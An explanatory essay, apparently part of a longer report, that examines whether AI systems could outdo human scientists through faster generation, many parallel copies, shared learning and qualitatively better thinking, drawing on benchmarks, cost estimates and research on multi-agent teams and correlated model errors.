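A two-gigahertz processor that did one operation per cycle would need about 50 seconds to write each token, or more than a minute per word, which is far slower than human conversation. DeepSeek's model writes about 78 tokens a second because its chips do many thousands of operations at once, much as the brain does.

It makes more sense to compare how fast people and models produce language. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second. The *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, lists measured speeds for models.

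| Speaker or model | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Person speaking | 3.3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 67 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 89 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 94 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum effort | 235 | 71 |
| Celeris-1, the fastest on the list | 1,581 | 474 |

The most capable models on this list are therefore 20 to 30 times as fast as speech. That is a big advantage, but far less than a factor of ten million. A supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on how smart a superintelligence could get says physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people. Ten thousand times the speed of speech would be 33,000 tokens a second, about 20 times the speed of Celeris-1.

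Even this comparison is rough. People have thoughts they never put into words, and a model may write pages of reasoning about something an expert would see at a glance. On the other hand, no scientist produces finished work at 150 words a minute, a rate at which a 6,000-word paper would take 40 minutes.

### Why models aren't faster

Memory speed limits these models more than arithmetic does. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second could, in theory, run DeepSeek's model at 10,000 tokens a second. But the weights are stored in separate memory chips and must be sent to the processor again for every token. At one byte per weight, that means moving 49 gigabytes each time. Memory that delivers five terabytes a second, roughly what a good AI chip had around 2025, allows about 100 tokens a second, which is close to the speeds in the table.

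Larger models tend to be slower because they have more weights to read. Spreading a model over several chips helps at first, since each chip has less to read. But Cerebras (2026), a company that makes unusually large chips, explains that the chips have to synchronise after every layer, and this takes longer with each added chip. Past a certain point, adding chips makes the model slower. Providers also serve many customers each time they read the weights, which makes tokens cheaper but each answer slower.

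Cerebras gets round the memory problem by using a whole silicon wafer as one chip, with 900,000 cores and the memory beside them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on these chips at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed and about 225 times the speed of speech. A large model can still be fast on such hardware. Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, reached 981 tokens a second, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model*.

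Whole tasks sped up less than the writing did. Cerebras reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished a set of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times faster than before, and a set of difficult exam questions 6.9 times faster. Cerebras sells the chips, so these are probably favourable examples. The shortfall follows from Amdahl's law, which Sotala gives in its original form, for programs split across several processors. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *n* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

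1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If the writing really did go 14 times faster, a 5.6-fold gain means that writing had taken up about 88% of the time. The other 12% was presumably spent on things like running code and waiting for other programs to respond. Even infinitely fast writing would then speed up these tasks less than ninefold. In laboratory science, the remaining time also includes experiments, so the limit on the speedup is likely to be much lower.

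### What more hardware can buy

Past a certain point, extra chips don't make a single train of thought faster, but they can make the model larger, and larger models usually predict text better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error fell by about 11% for each tenfold increase in the compute used to train it. Even small improvements in prediction have repeatedly come with new abilities. A larger model also needs more training text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, beat a model four times its size trained with the same compute, because Chinchilla had trained on far more text.

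Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute available for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better algorithms as extra compute. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to about 11.

Larger models can also store more knowledge. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can hold about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. If this holds for a model with 1.6 trillion weights, it could store about three trillion bits, around 3,000 times Landauer's estimate of what a person retains over a lifetime.

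The leading models also have context windows of a million tokens, or 750,000 words. This is enough for about 100 research papers, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Bostrom expects larger working memories to let machines grasp intuitively the complex relationships that people have to work through step by step. A model could certainly have held Swanson's papers on fish oil and on Raynaud's syndrome in its context window at the same time. It is less certain that the model would have noticed the connection, since Genewein and colleagues list very long inputs among what current models still handle poorly.

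### Thinking for longer

With more hardware, a model can also do more reasoning on each question. Developers let users choose how much reasoning a model does, and Artificial Analysis tests the same models at several settings. Its index combines nine tests, including hard physics problems and scientific work on a computer. The table shows each model's score, with the average cost per task in brackets.

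| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 ($1.42) | 35 ($0.98) | 39 ($4.47) |
| Medium | 52 ($2.73) | 48 ($2.45) | 43 ($5.56) |
| High | 55 ($3.24) | 52 ($3.46) | 47 ($7.54) |
| Extra high | 55 ($3.66) | 57 ($6.05) | 50 ($10.85) |
| Maximum | 57 ($6.24) | 59 ($10.04) | 49 ($12.99) |

Longer reasoning makes the same model much more capable, but the gains shrink as reasoning increases. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting from low to medium roughly doubles the cost and adds nine points. Going from extra high to maximum adds only two points and doubles the time per task, from 9.4 to 19.2 minutes according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Fable 5.1 loses a point at its top setting, though a difference that small could be chance.

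The gains from longer thinking inevitably flatten somewhat, because the remaining questions are the hard ones. A model that misunderstands a problem at the start can also spend its extra time building on the mistake. Better training often achieves more than longer thinking. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

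Falling prices help offset the diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, the time a model could spend thinking on the same budget would double every six months, and a project that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

### Stamina and new hardware

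Bostrom notes that brains tire after a few hours of work and start to decline permanently after a few decades. Processors don't get tired, so a machine that never stops works nearly five times as many hours as a researcher who works 1,800 hours a year, apart from any advantage in speed. Sotala points out that a machine also needn't be capable of boredom. That would be useful in science, where somebody often has to look through a thousand nearly identical slides.

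But tireless hardware doesn't guarantee that an AI system can keep working on a long project. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the earlier Claude Fable 5 as able to tackle tasks lasting days that previous models couldn't sustain. A long project eventually overflows the context window, so an agent has to decide what to write down and what to forget, and one early mistake can ruin days of work. Developers have to train models to handle these problems.

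Software can also move to a better computer, while a human scientist can't move to a better brain. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, moved to Cerebras chips, and the company says it kept the same weights and numerical precision, so the model had nothing to relearn. Genewein and colleagues add that operators can pause a program for as long as they like and then resume it, and that a system might be able to change computers while running.

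Some writers go further and imagine a "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers and then run on them. Suppose each new generation of computers doubles the researchers' speed, and the first takes two years to develop. The second would take one year, the third six months, and the infinite series would be finished within four years. Sotala points out that this works only until something else becomes the bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers. A chip factory takes years to construct, and faster designers wouldn't shorten steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

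### A very fast dog

These advantages might be worth little if the thinking is poor. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours, but the dog would still think like a dog. Similarly, speeding up a mediocre scientist might only produce mediocre ideas faster.

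The usual reply is that time can make up for a lack of talent when it is possible to check the answers. If each independent attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A solver that is right 1% of the time has a 95% chance of finding the answer within 300 attempts. At ten minutes each, these would take about two days, or much less if many copies worked at once. The solver also needs a way to recognise the right answer. Lean can check a formal proof, and tests can often check a computer program. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had a fairly weak model try to fix real software faults. It solved 16% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each.

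Search can improve an AI system's underlying judgment as well as its individual answers. When the October 2017 version of AlphaGo played whichever move its network preferred without searching, it had a rating of 3,055 on DeepMind's scale. When it used the same network to explore possible continuations before each move, its rating was 5,185. DeepMind also trained the network to imitate the moves that search had chosen. The network learned to pick moves that had previously required search, and later searches improved because they used a stronger network.

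The dog fails however many times it tries, because its *p* is zero. A model that can solve a hard problem once in a thousand tries is far better off, but speed is a weak substitute for knowing where to look. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every line would have to become 1.5 million times faster (35^4) to see just four moves further, counting each side's moves separately. Genewein and colleagues note that brute force fails even in chess, and that the big gains came from searching more cleverly.

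Much of science also lacks a quick way to check an answer. Where Brown and colleagues had no automatic test, they tried choosing the most common answer or having another model pick the best one. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, although the correct answer was often among the attempts. A fast but mediocre thinker could quickly write thousands of proposals for which disease to study next, but somebody with better judgement would still have to read them.

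## Copying and shared memory

Making hundreds of attempts at a problem at once takes many equally skilled solvers, and human skill is very hard to copy. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that none had succeeded using published papers alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people at a laboratory where the laser already worked. Scientists pass on much of their skill through such contact, and every newcomer needs years to pick it up.

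A trained model's skill is in its weights, which are easy to copy, and the copy can do whatever the original can. DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion weights fill 1.6 terabytes at one byte each, and a connection of 100 gigabits a second could send them to another data centre in about two minutes. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can also copy a program's memory at a given moment. If an agent has worked on a proof for three days and sees ten ways to continue, its operators can make ten copies with its memory of those three days and try all ten ways at once. They can also train one specialist, run as many copies as they need, and shut the copies down later without losing anything.

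### How many copies could run

Copying the file costs almost nothing, but each copy needs hardware to run on. *Counting AGIs* describes the usual way to estimate how many copies a developer could run, which is to assume that it reuses the machines that trained the model. Suppose training took 10^27 operations over 100 days. That is about twice the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the machines deliver

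10^27 ÷ 8,640,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second

A model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs two trillion operations per token. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second therefore needs

100 × 2 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^14 operations per second

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 580,000 copies, each writing about 30 times as fast as a person speaks. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the same method to estimate that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each at ten tokens a second. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected millions of copies of a later model and called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

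This calculation counts only arithmetic, but memory often runs out first. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI progress, gives an example of 1,000 imagined chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory, running a model of ten trillion weights. The weights take up five terabytes on each chip. Most of the rest holds what the copies have read and written so far, and it has room for 440 copies per chip if each has a context of 20,000 tokens. The 1,000 chips can then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. Running each copy 30 times faster, at 1,350 tokens a second, would reduce the number of copies 440-fold, to 1,000.

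Long contexts slow a model's output because the chips have to reread the whole stored context for each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast 3.4 million of Nvidia's recent chips could run Kimi K2.6, given that real chips reach only about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory speed. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could together write 20 billion tokens a second, but with 128,000 they could write only 500 million. The same 40-fold drop would cut the 580,000 copies to about 15,000. An agent doing research is likely to need long contexts, since it has to keep papers, code and earlier results in view.

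Another approach starts from the number of tokens a company's models produce. Epoch AI estimates in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would match 80 million people if its tokens were worth as much as human ones. But its tokens may be worth less. On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, and at that rate it matches between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a median estimate of seven million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. These digital workers can do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do.

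The number has probably grown a lot since. That estimate assumed OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and about half of its compute that year went to running models. If nothing else had changed, these figures would raise the median to about 13 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

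### Passing on what a copy learns

Copies of an AI system start out identical, but they soon learn different things because each works on its own part of a problem. They can share what they learn by sending text, sharing changes to their weights, or transferring a memory directly from one copy to another.

Agents already routinely share text by sending messages, editing the same code and leaving notes in shared files, much as human colleagues do. But messages leave things out, and short ones can hold a team back. *TeamGym (2026)* tests teams whose members each have different information. Raising the limit on each message from 32 tokens to 128 (a few sentences) increased the teams' success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but a limit of 256 tokens brought no further gain.

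Sharing changes to weights is the basis of an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Suppose *N* copies of a model each study different material. Copy number *i* calculates *g_i*, a list of how its errors would change if each weight went up slightly. The copies then average their lists and all make the same adjustment:

new weights = old weights − step size × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) ÷ N

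Each copy has now learned from all the material, although it studied only its own share. Copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange a trillion numbers each time they share what they have learned. A 20-word sentence carries only about 100 bits, at the earlier estimate of one bit per character.

Hinton contrasts this with what he calls "mortal" computation. A brain's knowledge depends on the quirks of its own neurons, so a list of one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else, and the knowledge dies with the brain. People can teach only by saying or doing things that others try to imitate. Digital weights work the same way on any suitable machine, so they can outlive the hardware and any number of copies can use them. Hinton accepts that hardware could use far less energy if it didn't have to behave identically everywhere.

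He is clearly right about training, because developers already train large models by averaging updates from thousands of chips. Google has also used a version of this method for its phone keyboard, where phones calculate updates from what people type and a server averages them. But averaging works only while the copies stay similar. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of image-recognition models that had all started from the same trained model, and the averaged model was more accurate than the best individual one. Averaging models that started from different random weights usually produces something useless, because the same weight has a different function in each model.

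Moving a memory directly between minds is difficult for the same reason. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each knows everything the others learned in the previous hour. He says this requires a standard format, which the first brains copied into software would lack. Copies of the same language model store context in the same format, so one can load another's stored context and continue from there. Different models lack a common format, but in 2025 Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained small networks to translate one model's stored context into a form another could use. Pairs of models connected this way were about 3% to 5% more accurate than pairs that exchanged text. Nobody can yet do the same for a skill, which is spread across billions of weights along with everything else the model knows.

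### Learning on the job

Hinton's argument applies to AI scientists at work only if models keep learning after their developers release them, and they mostly don't. Genewein and colleagues say that the weights of today's models are frozen once training ends, and they list continual learning among the ingredients still missing for AGI. If an agent discovers that an instrument reads 2% too high, it can write this down for other agents to look up. Written notes work well for facts, but less well for the kind of skill Collins studied, which people found hard to put into words.

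One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. When a network trains only on new material, the changes can overwrite what it learned before, so developers usually mix in old material or train again from an earlier point. A bad update to shared weights also puts the same error in every copy at once, whereas a person who learns something false misleads only a few colleagues, so developers have to test a changed model again before they can trust it.

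Some products do learn from use. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a code editor, said that every couple of hours it was updating the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, based on which suggestions people had accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But Cursor was getting hundreds of millions of requests a day, and programmers accepted or rejected each suggestion within seconds, whereas few scientific ideas are judged that quickly.

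Developers can also pass knowledge between models more slowly, by training the next model on what the current one has produced. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, where each generation learns from the last one's books. It has worked very well in games such as Go, where a program's moves can be judged by whether they led to a win. Elsewhere, training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. A research group that worked this way would need a way to filter out its bad results before passing on the rest.

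### Do teams of agents work?

Bostrom thought that a group of copies would cooperate much better than people do. Human organisations waste effort because their members want different things, while a "copy clan" would have one goal. Sotala made a similar claim, but according to a commentary on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, copies might not cooperate so easily. Cooperation might depend on how the programs work, and some self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine.

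Copies that want the same thing still have to decide who does what and keep track of what the others have done. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this overhead by comparing single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, all with the same tools and total compute. On financial analysis, where a coordinator could give each agent a separate part of the problem, teams scored up to 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, where agents could search in different directions, the gain was 9.2%. On a planning test set in a game, where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%.

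Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, because there was less to gain and coordination still used compute. Teams whose members worked separately and pooled their results amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator who checked the work. The researchers' formula for predicting scores explained only 37% of the variation, so the exact thresholds are unlikely to hold everywhere, but it picked the best design in 87% of new cases.

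*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning (2026)* reports a similar result for questions whose answers depend on a chain of facts. It also compares agents and teams using equal amounts of compute, which is fair if compute is scarce. But people make copies to use more compute than one agent could. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that, on its own test of research tasks such as finding the board members of many companies, a lead agent with several assistants scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic thought they worked mainly because they used enough tokens. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for its proof about fluid flow, and a single agent would have needed far longer to do as much work.

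Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could "talk" to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers. But if 580,000 copies each sent a 128-token message, the chief executive would have to read 74 million tokens, 74 times what fits in a million-token context window. It would have to read the messages in batches or have other copies summarise them, in which case those copies would do the work of middle managers. An AI organisation could still have far fewer layers than a human one of the same size.

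### The same blind spots

If one copy misunderstands a problem, the others may well misunderstand it in the same way. Even separately trained models have this weakness to some extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

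This greatly reduces the value of asking many copies for their judgement. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the estimates of *N* copies is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand copies provide about as much evidence as ten independent judges, and so do a million. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as two. If a laboratory asked a thousand copies whether a drug was likely to work and 950 gave the same answer, it would have much less evidence than that agreement suggests.

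Copies also tend to produce the same ideas. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic (5%) were left after they removed near-duplicates. That model is now old, and newer ones may repeat themselves less. Randomness in how a model picks its words adds some variety, which is why repeated attempts fixed so many more software faults in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. But it can't help with a problem that the model misreads every time.

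Operators can make copies more varied by giving them different instructions, papers to read or further training in different subjects. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, and that teams gain mostly from doing more at once. They consider it an open question how much more a group of near-identical models can achieve together than its members could separately. Deeper differences would help by widening the group's range of ideas, but they would also make it harder to average updates or hand over contexts, since both depend on the copies being alike.

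### What a thousand copies add

Adding researchers usually leads to more discoveries, but not proportionally more, because some researchers duplicate each other's work and the most promising projects get taken first. Economists call the first problem "stepping on toes" and often represent it by making output proportional to *N* to some power λ between 0 and 1. Nobody knows the right value for AI researchers, so the figures below are only illustrations. They give the output of *N* copies as a multiple of one copy's output.

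| Copies | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 (no loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 178 | 1,000 |
| 580,000 | 760 | 21,000 | 580,000 |

If output grows with the square root of the number of copies (an exponent of 0.5), a thousand copies produce about 32 times as much as one. Doubling the output takes four times as many copies.

The exponent also determines whether it is better to have more copies or faster ones. In AI 2027's example, a company could run 440,000 copies at a low speed or 1,000 copies 30 times as fast. If a copy's output rises in proportion to its speed, an exponent of 0.5 gives √440,000 ≈ 660 for the slow copies and 30 × √1,000 ≈ 950 for the fast ones, so the smaller group produces more. With an exponent of 0.75, the larger group produces about three times as much. The two groups produce the same amount when the exponent is about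 0.56.

The losses are smaller when the copies work on unrelated problems. A thousand copies spread evenly over 100 fields, with an exponent of 0.5 in each, would produce 100 × √10 ≈ 316 times as much as one copy. Copies can also avoid some duplication by keeping a shared list of who is working on what. Human scientists often can't do this, because rival groups keep their plans secret. But copies that all find the same ideas appealing may crowd into the same projects more than people do. It isn't clear whether the exponent for copies would be higher or lower than for people.

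Human researchers also duplicate each other's work, so diminishing returns don't remove the advantage of numbers. If the exponent is 0.5 for both people and copies, and each copy is as good as a human researcher, then 500,000 copies would produce ten times as much as a field of 5,000 people. That is far less than the hundredfold difference in headcount, but it would still be an extraordinary rate of progress for any field.

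William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a more optimistic assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the number of copies the world can run at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, because more efficient models would multiply it by 10 and more hardware by 2.5. They assume that research effort grows just as fast, but acknowledge that others may disagree. If the exponent were 0.5, output would grow fivefold a year instead. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, so even then AI's contribution would soon overtake it if these trends continued and the copies could do the work.

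## Whether machines could think better, and not only faster

More copies of a scientist are little help with a problem that none of them can work out. Some problems may need a better thinker, which is what Bostrom meant by quality superintelligence. A practical test of whether one mind thinks better than another is to see if it can solve a problem that no number of copies of the other would solve in a reasonable time.

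Computer programs can certainly differ in this way. Suppose a van has to visit 30 towns by the shortest route. A program that tries every order has to check

30! = 30 × 29 × 28 × … × 1 ≈ 2.7 × 10^32 routes

Checking every possible route through 30 towns, at a billion routes a second, would take about eight million billion years. A million computers would still need eight billion years. A method published in 1962 finds the best way through each small group of towns and builds longer routes from those results. It takes about 30² × 2^30 ≈ 10^12 steps, or 16 minutes at a billion steps a second. No realistic amount of hardware would make checking every route as fast.

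### Chimpanzees, children and Einstein

The usual example of such a difference between minds is that chimpanzees can't learn calculus. Sotala repeats Bostrom's observation that animals don't reach human abilities even when "intensely trained by human instructors". A million chimpanzees would do no better at calculus than one, because none would understand any of it. But a chimpanzee's brain is built from the same kinds of cells as a human one and has about a third as many neurons. If a threefold difference in the number of neurons and some changes in organisation had this effect, a machine might not need wholly new principles to be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees.

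The example is imperfect because humans also went without calculus for some 300,000 years, and a person who grew up alone would never invent it. Part of the gap between the species therefore comes from language and culture, which machines trained on human writing already share.

Soares compares hours of work by trained engineers with hours of work by six-year-olds. The children have language and human brains, but no number of them could design a jet engine by next year. The main thing they lack is training, though, and in 20 years some of them could do the job. The comparison shows that hours of thought aren't interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence that any adult mind has a permanent limit.

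Experts are better than novices largely because they have learned what to notice. Sotala retells the story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was also too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known was there. At first he couldn't explain his decision and put it down to extra-sensory perception. A novice might have reached the same conclusion by careful reasoning, but far too late.

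*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* gives Einstein as a human example, arguing that he made key discoveries faster than the rest of theoretical physics combined because he was smarter in some respects than every other scientist of his century. This claim is probably too strong. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics of special relativity before 1905, and David Hilbert came close to the equations of general relativity in 1915, after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem. Without Einstein, physicists might have needed another decade or two, which would be a large but finite difference in quality.

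### Holding more in view

A machine could think better by considering far more things together. A person with four chunks in working memory has six pairs to compare, since *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In a standard language model, each layer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a context of a million tokens contains about 500 billion pairs.

Chunks and tokens are different units, however. A chemist's chunk might be "benzene ring", along with everything the chemist associates with it, while a token is often just part of a word. A context window is more like open books on a desk than the few ideas a reader has in mind. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of tokens. A million tokens form about 170 million billion groups of three, so a model can't examine them all and has to build complicated relationships from simpler ones. A larger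 memory makes it possible for a model to notice a five-way interaction, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

*GraphNIAH* (2026) tests how well models reason over long inputs that describe real-world networks. In one task, the model has to count the points that can be reached by following links, which requires finding and combining many scattered facts. At a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 73%. Gemini's accuracy fell from 87% on the shallowest questions to 64% on the deepest, but each figure comes from a few dozen questions, so part of the drop may be chance.

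Nobody could do this task in their head, but a short computer program could do it perfectly, and both models can write one. The results suggest that today's models have access to far more information at once than a person does, but use it unreliably. More reasoning would probably help, since the test used the low reasoning setting.

### Built-in machinery for mathematics or chemistry

About a quarter of the human cortex deals mainly with vision. This is why people recognise a friend's face at once, without working out the distances between the eyes and nose. Nobody has comparable machinery for algebra or molecules, so mathematicians and chemists have to use abilities that evolved for other things. A machine could have a specialised module for each subject, and might detect that a proof will fail as easily as people see that a chair is broken.

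Training already produces special machinery of this kind on a small scale. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The network had turned each number into an angle and was combining the angles with rules such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

No programmer had told it to do this, and it is hard to imagine a person adding up that way.

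In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones at their own tasks. That may be true of a single mechanism, but a general system can contain or call on many specialised parts. Human chemists can also call on specialised tools such as AlphaFold, so the machine gains an advantage over them only if the specialised part also affects which ideas occur to it.

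Hand-designed modules have a poor record. The computer scientist Richard Sutton pointed out in 2019 that general methods that use more compute have repeatedly outperformed AI methods with human knowledge built in. If that continues, a machine's special sense for chemistry is more likely to come from training on chemistry than from a module based on an engineer's idea of how a chemist thinks.

### Editing a mind and measuring the result

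Developers can also change a model, test it, and keep the change if it helps. Suppose a model answers half the questions on a test correctly, and an edit might raise its score by one percentage point. If the old and new versions each answer *n* different questions, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores is about

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*)

With 20,000 questions each, this is half a percentage point, so the developer would probably notice the improvement. Giving both versions the same questions makes the comparison even more precise. A trial of a memory drug would take months to collect that much data, and it couldn't test the same person with and without the drug at the same time. Evolution is far slower. A useful mutation can take many thousands of years to spread, while a developer can install a better model everywhere in a day.

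Engineers still understand too little about what a model's weights do to improve it by editing them directly. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in one of their models that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. The change was precise, but it didn't make the model any smarter. Most improvements still come from changing the training and seeing what happens.

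Developers also tend to improve whatever they can measure. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, mentions an experiment in which O'Neill, Ghosal and colleagues gave models extra training in proposing hypotheses. After the training, another model rated their hypotheses as more feasible but less novel. A laboratory that tracked only feasibility would have counted this as progress. Editing should therefore improve mathematical skill, which can be tested reliably, faster than it improves scientific taste.

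### Are people already universal thinkers?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any machine could do a better kind of thinking than people can. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He compares them to a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. On this view, machines could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by using computers. The view fits well with the fact that brains can do category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics that evolution never selected them for.

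DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, takes a similar position in *why do people think humans are stupid*, arguing that the only concepts people can't grasp are those too large for working memory, and that pen and paper can fix that. A commenter replied by asking at what IQ a person becomes universal. If nearly everyone is universal, then a person can be universal and still never understand quantum physics. If only some people are, there seems to be no sharp line between them and everyone else, and a machine could be further along the same scale.

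Even if Deutsch is right, universality allows enormous differences in the time and memory a task takes. Kelly notes in The Technium that all computers are equivalent only if we ignore both. A person with a pencil could in principle run DeepSeek's model, which needs about 100 billion operations per token. At ten seconds per operation and with no sleep, the first token would take about 32,000 years. Similarly, both programs for planning the van's route are correct in principle, but only one is practical for 30 towns.

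In the same debate, one participant accepted that a machine might quickly solve problems that would take human scientists centuries, but still didn't think this gap was as large as the one between chimpanzees and people. That distinction could be important for philosophy, but it makes no difference to someone waiting for a cure whether people would need 300 years to find it or could never find it.

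Halford's experiment with bar charts suggests that pen and paper don't fully make up for a small working memory. His participants might have related all five variables by breaking the problem down over several hours, but a scientist explores thousands of possible connections and can't spend hours on each. If Deutsch is right, though, people could eventually understand anything a machine discovered, provided someone explained it well enough.

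### Can a model surpass the people it learned from?

A model that learns by imitating people, as language models first do, can become better than the people it imitates. The simplest example comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on records of online games, giving them only the moves and results, not the rules. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500.

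They did it by averaging out mistakes. A weak player usually makes reasonable moves and occasionally a terrible one, but different players blunder in different ways. A model that copies the whole range of human moves will copy the blunders too, so the researchers made the model favour its most probable move by lowering a setting called temperature. This works like a vote among all the players in the data, which often produces better moves than any one of them would make alone.

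A vote has limits. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found that the method fails when the training data isn't varied enough. A rating of 1500 is also a long way below a grandmaster's. If all the players misunderstand a position in the same way, the model will learn their misunderstanding.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this and two other ways a model can outdo the experts it learns from. They invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each knew some of them, then trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. In one test, each expert got only 20% of the facts right, but a model trained on 100 such experts got over 80% right. About 20 experts gave the correct answer to each question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers, so the correct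 answer was usually the most common one.

Even if experts share the same misconceptions, a model can still do well by relying on whoever knows the subject. It doesn't need to know who the experts are, as long as people write more about what they understand. A model trained on the internet can then be good at both law and cryptography, though hardly any lawyers are cryptographers. But people also write a great deal about things they don't understand, which can make this less reliable.

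The third way is to combine facts that different experts know but no single expert has put together. Suppose one expert has written that a woman works for a company, and another that the company is based in a particular town. A model that has learned both facts, and how such facts fit together, can infer which town she works in, although neither expert could. Swanson's discovery about fish oil combined facts in this way.

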